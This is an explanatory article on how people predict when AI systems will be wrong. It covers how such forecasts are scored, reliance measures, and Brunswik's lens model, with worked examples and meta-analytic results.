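# How well people predict when AI systems will fail, and which cues they use

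## What it means to predict an AI error, and how accuracy is scored

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as a radiologist reading a computer's finding or a student reading a chatbot's answer, have to guess which outputs are wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists study how accurate these guesses are and what people base them on. A *cue* is anything a person can observe that may indicate whether the system will be right or wrong, such as the topic of a question or the length of the answer. The *criterion* is what the person is trying to predict, which here is whether the system's output is correct.

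Suppose a volunteer on a wildlife survey has 100 photographs of birds and an app that names the species in each. The app gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Before seeing its answers, the volunteer flags 15 photographs that she expects it to get wrong. Six of those 15 are among the 10 errors.

### Four questions that studies often mix

The app fails 10 times in 100 overall, and this share of errors is the *base rate*. The volunteer could know the base rate exactly without knowing which photographs the app is likely to get wrong.

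A *failure forecast* is a person's prediction, before seeing the output, of whether the app will fail on one particular photograph. The volunteer can base this forecast only on the case itself (the bird is distant, the light is poor) and what she remembers of the app's earlier performance.

Once the app's answer is on the screen, she can judge whether it is wrong, which is called *error detection*. She now has more cues, since the answer itself may look odd, but she can also succeed without understanding the app. If she knows her gulls, she will catch a wrongly named gull by recognising the bird. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, asked people to predict whether a system that answers questions about pictures would get a given question right. They hid the system's answers because participants could otherwise have checked them against the pictures. A good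 score at error detection may therefore reflect knowledge of the subject, the system, or both, while a good failure forecast requires some idea of where the system is weak.

People can also be asked to predict the system's exact output. The volunteer might predict that the app will call this young herring gull a buzzard, rather than just that it will get the bird wrong. Chandrasekaran's group called this knowledge prediction and had participants pick the system's answer from the 1,000 it could give. The task works even when a question has no correct answer. If someone asks what colour the umbrella is and the picture contains no umbrella, the system will still answer, and a person may be able to guess what it will say. The two tasks need different baselines, because a score of 50% would be poor for predicting whether the system will be right but impressive for predicting its exact answer.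 In a follow-up by Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, a participant who always predicted success would have scored 58.29%. For exact answers, someone who always gave the system's most common answer overall would have scored 13.4%, and someone who knew its most common answer to each question would have scored 31.43%.

Misjudging how often an AI is correct overall and misjudging whether it is correct in a particular case have different remedies, so confusing the two mistakes has practical consequences. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates a person's prior belief about how often the AI is correct from the belief they should hold after looking at the case. Someone with a wrong prior may only need to see the system's accuracy on test data. Someone with the right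 prior who still doubts the wrong cases may need a better display of the information, or a stronger incentive to use it.

### Cues and the error boundary

A cue can be useless for predicting whether an AI system is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) built a used-car pricing task in which an AI system assessed each car once from its photographs and once from its specifications. They chose the cars so that the system's overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether the two assessments agreed or conflicted. Agreement was still a cue, because people could see it and might well take it as a sign of correctness, but it could not help them predict whether the advice was right.

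Informative cues show where a system's *error boundary* lies, which is the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the error boundary as a function that takes an input x and the model's output h(x), and returns "true" if the output is correct for that input and "false" if it is not. The error boundary is different from the model's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one output from inputs that get another. In the bird app, the decision boundary runs between the photographs it labels "common gull" and those labelled "herring gull". The error boundary might run between adult gulls, which the app names correctly, and young ones, which it does not.

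The user has a rough mental version of this function. Bansal and colleagues define it as a second function, which maps the features the person can see to "true" or "false". These features may differ from those available to the classifier. In their running example, a classifier advises a doctor on whether a patient is likely to return to hospital within 30 days. The doctor may know that the patient does not take his medication, which the electronic record omits, while the classifier may have recent trends in the patient's measurements.

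Two properties of an error boundary, parsimony and stochasticity, plausibly affect how easily people can learn it, and Bansal and colleagues tested both in experiments. Parsimony is how simply the boundary can be described. A classifier that fails on young patients with low blood pressure has a simple boundary, which becomes more complicated if the classifier also fails on older patients with high blood pressure. Stochasticity is the degree to which cases the classifier gets right and wrong are mixed on each side of the boundary. If the classifier always fails on young patients with low blood pressure and never elsewhere, the boundary has no stochasticity. If it gets 10% of those patients right, a doctor who has learned the rule perfectly will still make some wrong forecasts.

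Bansal and colleagues give three sources for this residue. The model may get some cases near its decision boundary wrong because it was kept simple. The outcome itself may be partly unpredictable from the available data. Cases that differ for the model may also look identical to the person, as when the app names one blurred sparrow correctly and misnames another that looks the same to the volunteer. She can't tell such cases apart by paying closer attention, and a fair account of human accuracy has to allow for this limit, which is one purpose of the lens model in the next section.

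### Scoring the volunteer's forecasts

The volunteer's 100 forecasts fall into four groups.

| | App wrong | App right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Her *hit rate* is the share of errors she flagged, 6 out of 10, or 0.60. Her *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct cases she flagged, 9 out of 90, or 0.10. The gap between the two rates reflects her *discrimination*, meaning how well she separates the cases the app gets wrong from those it gets right. Someone who flagged photographs at random would have equal rates on average.

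Percent correct is the most natural score and the most misleading one. The volunteer was right about 6 errors and 81 successes, so she scores 87%. A colleague who always predicts that the app will be right, without opening the photographs, scores 90%. Compared with the colleague, she gains a point for each case she flags that the app got wrong and loses a point for each one it got right, so flagging raises her score only if the app got more than half of the flagged cases wrong. That is very hard to achieve when the app errs in only 10% of cases. She flagged 6 errors and 9 successes, so she ends up three points behind.

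Yet her flags are plainly worth having. A flagged photograph is wrong 40% of the time and an unflagged one about 5% of the time. If the survey can afford to send 15 photographs to an expert, hers will contain 6 errors, while 15 drawn at random would contain 1.5 on average. The correlation between her flags and the errors, counting each as 1 or 0, is

(6 × 81 − 9 × 4) / √(15 × 85 × 10 × 90) ≈ 0.42.

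The colleague's judgements never vary, so they have no correlation with anything.

Percent correct is also flawed because it depends on a person's caution as well as her insight. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that each case arouses some degree of suspicion and that the person flags any case above a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average suspicion aroused by wrong cases and by right ones. It is calculated by converting the hit and false-alarm rates to positions on the normal curve and subtracting the second from the first, which gives about 1.5 for the volunteer. If she lowered her threshold until her false-alarm rate reached 0.30,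 while her d′ stayed the same, her hit rate would rise to about 0.84. She would catch about eight of the ten errors instead of six, but her percent correct would drop from 87% to about 71%.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold produces a curve. The *area under the curve* measures discrimination as one number that does not depend on where the person sets the threshold. It equals the probability that the person is more suspicious of a randomly chosen wrong case than of a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The volunteer's yes-or-no flags give 0.75, if ties count as half. If she had rated her suspicion on a fine scale, the same d′ would imply about 0.86, under the usual assumption that suspicion follows normal curves of equal width for right and wrong cases. Areas from ratings and areas from flags are therefore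 not directly comparable.

### When half the test cases are wrong

An experimenter can remove the advantage of always saying "right" by choosing equal numbers of right and wrong cases. Suppose the volunteer sees 50 photographs that the app gets wrong and 50 that it gets right, and her hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. She now flags 30 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones, and scores 75%. Her colleague, who always says "right", scores 50%. Her score has fallen 12 points and his has fallen 40, although neither has become better or worse at the task.

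Other figures change too. A flagged photograph is now wrong 86% of the time, up from 40%, and an unflagged one 31% of the time, up from about 5%. The correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.52. So a correlation from a balanced test set will not match one from ordinary use, even for the same person and the same app, and the 86% figure would greatly overstate how often flagged photographs are wrong on the survey. The two rates also might not stay the same, since a person who notices that half the answers are wrong may well start flagging more.

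A researcher who cannot choose the cases can reweight them. In the 2017 experiment, participants correctly forecast whether the picture-answering system would succeed or fail 59.88% of the time, while always forecasting success would have scored 61.52%. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave successes and failures equal weight, always forecasting success scored 50% and the participants scored 54.24%. Participants could therefore distinguish successes from failures slightly better than chance, which was not apparent from the unweighted percentages.

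### Calibration

When people state probabilities, their predictions can also be scored for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities of success and observed rates of success. If the volunteer says "90% likely to be right" about every photograph, she is perfectly calibrated, because the app is right on 90 of the 100, but she shows no discrimination. If she says 60% for the 15 photographs she flags and 95% for the other 85, she is calibrated and also shows discrimination, because the app is right on 9 of the flagged photographs and 81 of the others.

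She might instead say 10% for the flagged photographs and 99% for the rest. Her discrimination is the same, because she has sorted the photographs the same way, but the numbers are far too extreme. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The constant 90% scores 0.090, the calibrated pair of 60% and 95% scores 0.074, and the extreme pair scores 0.113. The overconfident forecaster therefore does worse on this measure than one who always states the base rate, even though she can tell which photographs the AI is more likely to get wrong.

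### Why reliance is a poor measure of prediction

Many experiments don't ask people to predict errors. They measure *reliance*, whether people act on the system's output, and treat that as a sign of what people expect. But reliance depends on more than the expected error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. It points out that people may have to rely on a system they don't highly trust.

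Whether someone relies on an AI's answer doesn't reliably show whether she expects it to be right. Suppose the volunteer thinks the app has only a 40% chance of naming a distant wader correctly. She expects an error, but if her own chance is 10% and nobody else is available, she should still enter the app's answer. In another photograph, the app reports a protected species whose presence would halt a building project. She thinks the app is 95% likely to be right, but she is still justified in holding the record back until an expert has looked. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe a person's mental model of an AI as including both expectations about the system and strategies for relying on it. They add that people who see an AI make errors may correctly lower their opinion of it but fail to notice that they would do no better themselves.

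Reliance is hard to measure. The simplest method counts how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's, but the person may have reached that answer alone. Researchers therefore use other measures, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) surveys. The switch fraction is how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree.

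The framework then divides the person's shortfall into two parts by comparing the person with two ideal decision-makers. The first follows the AI exactly as often as the person does, but always on the cases where following it has the best expected payoff. The second is also free to choose how often to follow the AI. Discrimination loss is the gap in expected payoff between the person and the first ideal decision-maker, and reliance loss is the gap between the first and the second. This division clears up a contradiction in the usual definition of over-reliance as accepting wrong advice. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little, yet most of its lost accuracy can come from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance under that definition.

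Nor does the accuracy of the final decisions settle how well someone predicts errors. Mishra and colleagues note that a team can improve because the person adopts correct advice more often or because the person tells correct from incorrect advice better, and the total is the same. They therefore sort decisions into four outcomes, according to whether the person followed or overrode the advice and whether doing so helped or hurt. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, make a similar separation with signal detection theory, though with the labels turned round: for them a "hit" is following correct advice and a "false alarm" is following incorrect advice. If the person sticks to any answer that the AI shares, and the two err independently, the accuracy of the final decisions is

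p_H · p_AI + p_H · (1 − p_AI) · (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) · p_AI · HR,

where p_H and p_AI are the accuracies of the person and the AI alone, and HR and FAR are the rates of following correct and incorrect advice when the two disagree.

Suppose the volunteer can name 70% of the birds unaided. When the app contradicts her, she adopts its answer half the time if it is right and a fifth of the time if it is wrong, so she tells its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. Under the formula, her accuracy is 0.63 + 0.056 + 0.135, or about 82%, compared with 90% for her colleague, who accepts every answer the app gives.

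## The lens model: splitting accuracy into cue validity, cue use and consistency

The volunteer's flags on the bird survey correlated 0.42 with the app's errors. The correlation alone does not show why it was not higher. Her photographs may contain few signs of where the app fails. She may look at the wrong features, or she may treat two equally blurred gulls differently because she saw one of them late in the day. The lens model separates these possibilities. Psychologists have applied it to doctors, weather forecasters, accountants and teachers, and it works the same way for someone predicting an AI system's errors, provided a researcher also analyses those errors.

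### From perception to social judgement

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the model to explain visual perception. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues recount in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that many psychologists of the 1930s studied illusions, while Brunswik thought they should study how people cope in natural surroundings. Someone judging how far away a house is cannot observe the distance directly. She infers it from cues such as the house's colour, its clarity and the size of its image on her retina. Any of these can mislead her. For example, mist can make a near house look faint. In Brunswik's diagram, lines spread out from the object to the cues in the middle, then converge on the person's judgement, as light does when it passes through a lens. Brunswik took the idea of the lens from his colleague Fritz Heider, who had little interest in experiments, and made it a basis for measurement.

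Brunswik called his approach probabilistic functionalism. It was probabilistic because he thought cues are only probable signs of what a person wants to know, and functionalist because he cared how well people's judgements serve them in their surroundings. He concluded that psychologists must study the surroundings as carefully as the person. For AI errors, this means a researcher needs to know how both people's doubts and the system's actual errors vary with the same cues.

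Brunswik also demanded *representative design*, meaning that experimenters should sample the cases they show people from the setting they want to draw conclusions about, just as they sample people from a population. To learn how well radiologists predict the errors of a scan-reading program, a researcher would take scans as they arrive at the hospital, with the usual mix of easy and hard ones. Picking the scans by hand can change how strongly each cue is related to errors and to the other cues. Mishra and colleagues' used-car task, in which agreement was uninformative by design, isolates how people respond to agreement but cannot show how well they would do in a market where agreement is informative. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues regret that many studies cite Brunswik without using representative design.

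Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception to professional judgement in 1955. He had 10 clinical psychologists estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from four features of their responses to an ink-blot test. The median clinician's estimates correlated 0.47 with the patients' scores on a standard intelligence test. Over the next two decades, Hammond and his colleagues used the approach to study how people learn from uncertain cues and why experts disagree, and named their framework *social judgement theory*. Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland's theory of attitude change has the same name but is unrelated.

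### The lens model equation

A lens model study needs a set of cases, the values of the cues for each case, the criterion and the person's judgement. If the criterion is whether an AI system's answer is wrong, the researcher can write it as 1 for wrong and 0 for right. The researcher then fits two linear regressions to the same cues. One finds the weights that best predict the criterion, Y_e, where the e stands for environment. The other finds the weights that best predict the person's judgement, Y_s, where the s stands for subject. Each regression splits its target into a predicted part, marked with a hat, and a leftover part:

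Y_e = Ŷ_e + ε_e

Y_s = Ŷ_s + ε_s

Achievement, r_a, is the correlation between Y_e and Y_s. If both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is the average of their product. Multiplying Ŷ_e + ε_e by Ŷ_s + ε_s gives four products. The remainder from a least-squares regression is uncorrelated with each of the cues, and so with any weighted sum of them. The products Ŷ_e × ε_s and ε_e × Ŷ_s therefore average zero, which leaves Ŷ_e × Ŷ_s and ε_e × ε_s.

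The average product of two such quantities equals their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. The predicted criterion has a standard deviation of R_e, the multiple correlation from the first regression, and its remainder has one of √(1 − R_e²). The same holds for the judgement and R_s. Writing G for the correlation between the two sets of predictions and C for the correlation between the two remainders gives the lens model equation:

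r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

Carolyn Hursch, Kenneth Hammond and Jack Hursch published the original decomposition in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker simplified it to this form the same year.

*Environmental predictability*, R_e, depends on the system and the available cues rather than on the person. When the system's error boundary is stochastic, R_e stays below 1 no matter how well the person judges.

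*Matching*, G, shows whether the person gives the cues the right relative importance. It equals 1 if her weights are in the same proportions as the best weights, even if they are all twice as large. It can be negative if she uses the cues in the wrong direction, for instance if she trusts the kind of answer that tends to be wrong.

*Consistency*, R_s, measures how closely a person's judgements follow the weights she gives the cues. People often judge identical cues differently the second time they see them, which lowers R_s.

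C covers whatever the two linear models miss. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, say that it can differ from zero because the researcher left out a cue or because the cues matter in a non-linear way. For example, the volunteer may have noticed that the app fails on photographs with a watermark. If the researcher has not listed watermarks among the cues, the volunteer's insight appears in C.

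R_s, the "consistency" term, measures only how well a *linear* model reproduces the judgements, so someone who applies a rule perfectly consistently can still have an R_s of 0. Suppose a student checks a chatbot's answers. The questions are easy or hard, the answers sound confident or hesitant, and all four combinations are equally common. She always doubts confident answers to hard questions and hesitant answers to easy ones, and she never doubts the others. Her doubts are uncorrelated with both difficulty and hesitancy, so R_s is 0. If the chatbot's errors follow the same pattern, R_e is also 0, C is 1, and all her judgements are correct.

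A low R_s may therefore mean that someone judges inconsistently, or that she follows a steady rule that is not a weighted sum. She may also compare each case with similar ones she remembers. Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2008), in *Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making*, describe a theory in which people fall back on such memories when a task does not let them learn a separate weight for each cue and add up the results. A researcher can distinguish inconsistency from a steady non-linear rule by showing some cases twice, since only an inconsistent person will judge the same case differently the second time.

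### A worked example

Suppose the student now rates how likely each of the chatbot's answers is to be wrong, and half of the answers are wrong. The researcher records three cues: how much uncertainty the chatbot expresses, how hard the question is for people, and how long the answer is. Each cue is scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cues are uncorrelated. Under these conditions, a cue's weight in each regression equals its simple correlation, so the weights for predicting errors are the cue validities, and the weights for predicting the student's ratings are her cue use. The numbers in this example are invented.

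| Cue | Weight for actual errors | Weight in the student's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Human difficulty | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Answer length | 0 | 0.4 |

The chatbot's uncertainty is the best sign of an error, but the student mostly goes by how hard the question looks to her. She also suspects long answers, which are no more likely to be wrong than short ones. When cues are uncorrelated, the multiple correlation is the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

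R_e = √(0.5² + 0.2² + 0²) = √0.29 ≈ 0.54

R_s = √(0.2² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = √0.45 ≈ 0.67

Matching is the sum of the products of the paired weights, divided by both multiple correlations:

G = (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.4) / (0.54 × 0.67) ≈ 0.55

If C is 0, achievement is 0.55 × 0.54 × 0.67, or 0.20.

Even a perfect linear judge would reach a correlation of only 0.54 with these three cues, so the student's 0.20 is less poor than it looks. If she learned the right relative weights but stayed as inconsistent as she is now, her achievement would rise to about 0.36. If she kept her present weights but applied them with perfect consistency, it would rise to about 0.30. She would need to do both to reach 0.54.

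The equation can also help a designer decide which mistake to correct. In this example, underweighting the best cue lowers the student's achievement more than using an irrelevant one does. If she swapped her weights on uncertainty and difficulty but still distrusted long answers, her achievement would rise to 0.29. Hiding the length of the answers from her would remove the variation it causes in her ratings but not her inconsistency, so her achievement would rise only to about 0.22.

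A computer could learn the student's weights from her past ratings and apply them consistently to new answers, a method psychologists call *bootstrapping*. Its expected achievement is G × R_e, which is the 0.30 figure for perfect steadiness in the example. This is higher than the student's own achievement, even though the computer uses the same weights she does, including the pointless one on length.

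### When the criterion is right or wrong

Lens model studies often have a criterion that varies by degrees, such as months of survival or a test score, whereas an AI system's answer is usually either right or wrong. The derivation still holds because least squares also works on 0s and 1s, but three things change in practice.

R_e can be low even when a person could know everything relevant. Suppose the bird app fails on 28% of distant photographs and 4% of near ones, and a quarter of all photographs are distant. It then fails 10% of the time overall. Suppose also that nothing else visible in a photograph helps predict its errors. Because the app still names most distant photographs correctly, someone who knew both failure rates exactly and applied them with perfect consistency would reach a correlation of only about 0.35, so an achievement of 0.30 would be excellent.

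The share of errors also affects the highest possible correlation. If a person's ratings follow a normal curve, their correlation with a right-or-wrong criterion cannot exceed about 0.80 when half the cases are wrong, or about 0.58 when one in ten is wrong. As with balanced test sets, correlations from systems with different error rates are therefore not directly comparable. The example used a chatbot that was wrong half the time because, at an error rate of one in ten, the student's R_e of 0.54 would have been close to the maximum.

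A linear regression on 0s and 1s can produce impossible predictions, such as a probability of error below zero. Many analysts prefer logistic regression because it keeps predictions between 0 and 1. However, its remainders can correlate with its predictions, so the two products that dropped out of the derivation no longer average exactly zero, and the equation holds only approximately.

Correlation has a blind spot whether the criterion is binary or not. If the student added 20 percentage points to every rating, or doubled the distance of each rating from her average, r_a would stay the same. The meteorologist Allan Murphy dealt with this in the 1980s by splitting up a *skill score*, which is the proportion by which a forecaster's mean squared error falls below that of someone who always states the base rate:

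skill = r_a² − (r_a − s_Y / s_O)² − ((m_Y − m_O) / s_O)²

Here m is the mean, s is the standard deviation, Y refers to the forecasts and O to the outcomes. The middle term penalizes forecasts that are too extreme or not extreme enough, and the last term penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average.

The volunteer's two sets of probabilities for the bird app show the difference. For the calibrated pair, 60% and 95%, r_a² was 0.176 and both penalties were close to zero, so her skill was about 0.18. For the extreme pair, 10% and 99%, her skill was 0.176 − 0.409 − 0.021, or about −0.25, and nearly all of the loss came from the 0.409 penalty for exaggeration.

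Thomas Stewart and Cynthia Lusk combined the two approaches in 1994 by replacing the correlation in Murphy's formula with the lens model's terms. They also separated out two sources of lost accuracy that the original lens model equation includes in its other terms. A displayed cue may be a poor measure of the feature it stands for, and the person may misread the display. For instance, a chatbot's stated confidence may poorly reflect its real uncertainty, and a hurried reader may miss the word "possibly".

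Even this fuller score treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad if they are equally far from the truth. Karelaia and Hogarth list this as a weakness of the method, particularly in studies of people at work. For a doctor checking an AI system's reading of a scan, failing to notice that the system missed a tumour is usually much worse than questioning a correct result.

### What people have achieved in other tasks

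Karelaia and Hogarth gathered half a century of lens model studies. Their working paper covers 259 task environments from 78 papers and almost 320,000 judgements. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers and reaches the same broad conclusions. In the working paper, achievement averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80, environmental predictability 0.79 and C only 0.05.

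These averages probably overstate how well people judge AI systems in everyday use. Most of the environments were laboratory tasks, and most let people practise over many trials. Where people had no chance to learn, average achievement was 0.44 and average matching was 0.70. Matching was also lower when there were more cues, averaging 0.88 with two or three and 0.71 with more than three. Someone reading a chatbot's answer is closer to the less favourable conditions, because they can attend to many cues, such as tone, length, layout, sources and subject, and usually get no practice with known results.

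Experts' matching averaged 0.68, against 0.83 for novices, although the experts' tasks were also less predictable. After adjusting for such differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their weights more consistently than novices but did not choose better ones. In the learning studies, telling people how cues relate to the criterion improved their use of the cues, while telling them only the outcomes had no clear effect.

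Users of AI systems generally have to find the cues for themselves. Among environments with more than three cues, achievement averaged 0.62 when people had to pick out or estimate the cues and 0.46 when the experimenter supplied them as a list of values. Matching was higher when people found the cues themselves, but consistency was lower. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that working out the values of the cues may be the key to good performance. Only 27 environments required people to do this, and they may have been easier in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

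Other researchers have included only studies without feedback or training, and have found lower correlations. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* (Kaufmann and Athanasou, 2009) combined 29 studies with 1,032 people and 43 tasks. The average correlation was 0.42, ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professional fields. Because the fields differ so much, the overall average is a poor guide to any particular task.

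Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, argued that faults in the studies make people's judgments look less accurate than they are. For example, using an unreliable test or splitting a continuous measure into two categories weakens correlations. They estimated what the correlations in 31 studies, covering 49 tasks, would have been without such faults. Average achievement rose from 0.39 to 0.45 and average matching from 0.63 to 0.77.

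| Studies | r_a | G | R_s | R_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, working paper, all tasks | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, working paper, tasks without learning | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Kaufmann and Athanasou | 0.42 | | | |
| Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, uncorrected | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, corrected | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

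Correcting for unreliability in the criterion is sensible, because a clinician is not to blame if an intelligence test gives a patient different scores on different days. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann also corrected for unreliability in people's judgements, which is harder to defend, because that unreliability causes real mistakes and is a large part of what R_s is supposed to measure. Among medical experts, the correction raised consistency from 0.81 to 0.96. The uncorrected figures are therefore the better guide to how accurately people judge, and the corrected ones to how much they know.

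The paper's claims about bootstrapping call for similar caution. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann report that the correction increases a linear model's average advantage over the person it imitates from 0.07 to 0.23, but the 0.23 compares a corrected figure for models (0.62) with an uncorrected one for people (0.39). With the corrected figure for people, 0.45, the advantage would be 0.17. The models still do better, as they did in the working paper, where models of judges averaged 0.64 and the judges themselves 0.55.

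People in these studies mostly judged things like illnesses, school results and business outcomes rather than AI errors. As a rough reading, the judgments of people without training or feedback correlate at about 0.4 with the outcomes, in tasks where the cues would allow about 0.7. We can't infer from averages in medicine or education whether AI errors are nearly as predictable from what users can see.

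### Objections to the method

A high R_s is poor evidence about how a person thinks, because a linear model can also fit the judgements of someone who never adds up cues. Suppose the student doubts an answer only if the question is hard *and* the answer sounds hesitant. If each cue is present half the time, independently of the other, a weighted sum of the two reproduces her doubts with an R_s of 0.82, which is higher than the average in the working paper.

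Defenders of the method accept this point and claim only that the model is a "paramorphic" representation, Paul Hoffman's 1960 term for one that reproduces the judgements without copying the steps that led to them. A researcher can learn that users distrust long answers, and that long answers are no worse than short ones, without knowing how users reach their judgements. This defence is weaker when the researcher wants to change how people judge. If the student follows a rule about hard questions with hesitant answers, telling her to "put less weight on difficulty" may not mean much to her.

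The fit may also be partly due to chance. Ten cues unrelated to a person's judgements will produce a multiple correlation of around 0.45 if the researcher fits them to only 50 judgements. In a quarter of the environments in the working paper, people made about 25 judgements or fewer. Researchers can correct for this by estimating the weights on some cases and testing them on others, which Karelaia and Hogarth consider the only real test of a model meant to replace a judge.

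A deeper problem is that the diagnosis depends on which cues the researcher chooses to measure. Suppose nobody had measured the length of the chatbot's answers. The student's ratings and the chatbot's errors would be the same, so her achievement would still be 0.20. But her matching would rise from 0.55 to 0.69, and her consistency would fall from 0.67 to 0.54, because the effect of length on her ratings would look like random variation. A researcher would conclude that she weighs the cues fairly well but needs to be more consistent, when in fact she consistently relies on length, which doesn't help predict the chatbot's errors.

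C can reveal some missing cues. If people draw on a valid cue that the researcher has missed, both remainders will contain it and C will rise. In the working paper, C averaged 0.13 when people had to find their own cues and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them, and it averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Experts seem to notice things that researchers fail to list. But C will not reveal a missing cue that has no validity, such as answer length in the example, because only the person's remainder contains it. Researchers can also check for missing cues by asking people what they look at and by showing them the same cases more than once. If the student gives an answer nearly the same rating each time she sees it, and R_s is still low, either a cue is missing or her rule is not linear.

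Correlated cues make G especially hard to interpret, as John Castellan pointed out in the 1970s. If the three cues in the student's task all had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, her G would be about 0.85 instead of 0.55, with the same weights. Hard questions would then tend to get long and hesitant answers, so it would matter less which of the three cues she relied on. Her predictions would be better, but the high G would not be evidence that she understood which cue matters. If a designer later changed the chatbot so that it sounded confident about everything, her misplaced reliance on the other cues would make her predictions worse.

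Karelaia and Hogarth find little sign that this problem distorts their averages, and matching was in fact lower where cues were correlated. They add that many of the studies used artificial tasks with uncorrelated cues. Cues were uncorrelated in 62% of the laboratory environments but in none of the field studies. The method is therefore least ambiguous in tasks that Brunswik would have considered unrepresentative.

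People may also switch between cues from case to case. For example, a reader may check the source and ignore the tone when a chatbot's answer contains a source, but go by the tone when it doesn't. Brunswik called this flexibility vicarious functioning and regarded it as central to how people cope with uncertainty. A regression estimates one fixed set of weights for all of a person's judgements, so sensible switching shows up as inconsistency. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge this limitation and call for methods that can capture the switching.

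These objections affect what a researcher may conclude from the equation's terms. The equation itself still holds, because it is an algebraic identity. Any estimate of R_e applies only to a linear combination of the listed cues. A person whose accuracy exceeds G × R_e × R_s has found something that the list or the weighted sum leaves out.

### Applying the lens to AI systems

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) used the lens model to build the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which describes how people judge AI systems. It distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, from its trustworthiness as a person perceives it. Cues connect the two, ranging from the system's outputs and accuracy figures to the look of its interface and its maker's logo.

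Four conditions determine how closely perception matches reality. A cue must be *relevant*, meaning that it is related to the system's trustworthiness. It must be *available* to the person, and she must *detect* it. She must also *utilise* it correctly, which means interpreting it properly and giving it suitable weight. The scheme comes from the psychologist David Funder's account of how people judge each other's personalities. Relevance corresponds to cue validity in the lens model and utilisation to cue use, while availability and detection are additions. For example, the quality of a system's training data may be highly relevant, but the developer may not disclose it, or may disclose it behind a faint link that people miss.

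The distinction matters because different faults can produce the same score. If the chatbot's interface did not show its uncertainty, the best of the student's three cues, her achievement would fall from 0.20 to about 0.10. It would fall by the same amount if the interface showed the uncertainty but she never noticed it. In the first case, even a perfect linear judge could reach only 0.20 with the remaining cues, so training her could help little, and the designer would have to display the uncertainty. In the second, a perfect linear judge could still reach 0.54, and somebody would only need to draw her attention to the uncertainty already on the screen.

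In the model, irrelevant cues can also influence people's judgments. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of human-like design, which can increase people's trust even though a developer can add it to a system of any quality.

The model differs from a standard lens model study in two ways. First, the criterion depends partly on the person, since actual trustworthiness means how well the system meets that person's own standards. A novice who wants to do better than she would alone may rightly consider a diagnostic system with 85% accuracy trustworthy, while an expert may rightly demand 95%. Second, the model covers how judgements pass from one person to the next. A developer tests a system and publishes an accuracy figure, a certifying body reads the figure and issues a label, and a user sees the label. Schlicker and colleagues call the figure and the label secondary cues, because they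 reflect somebody else's assessment. Secondary cues save effort, but they also pass on other people's mistakes and standards. A colleague's enthusiasm, for example, may be unrelated to the system's accuracy.

The model's main limitation for predicting errors is that it mostly concerns trust in a system as a whole. Schlicker and colleagues do note that users also have to decide whether a particular output is among the 5% that the documentation reports as incorrect. A certification label can improve a user's estimate of how often the system is wrong, but it cannot help with that decision because it is the same for every output. Only cues that vary from case to case, such as the tone of an answer or the blur of a photograph, can help.

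Q. Vera Liao and S. Shyam Sundar proposed a related model, MATCH, in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022). Drawing on communication research, they pay more attention to where cues come from and how people process them. Cues reach users through the content a system generates, what its makers disclose about it, and the way people interact with it. Users may examine a cue carefully or apply a rule of thumb, such as the assumption that a system which explains itself must be competent. In either case, a regression would show only that explanations raise people's trust. The difference matters to designers because bad explanations, as well as good ones, will reassure users who apply the rule of thumb.

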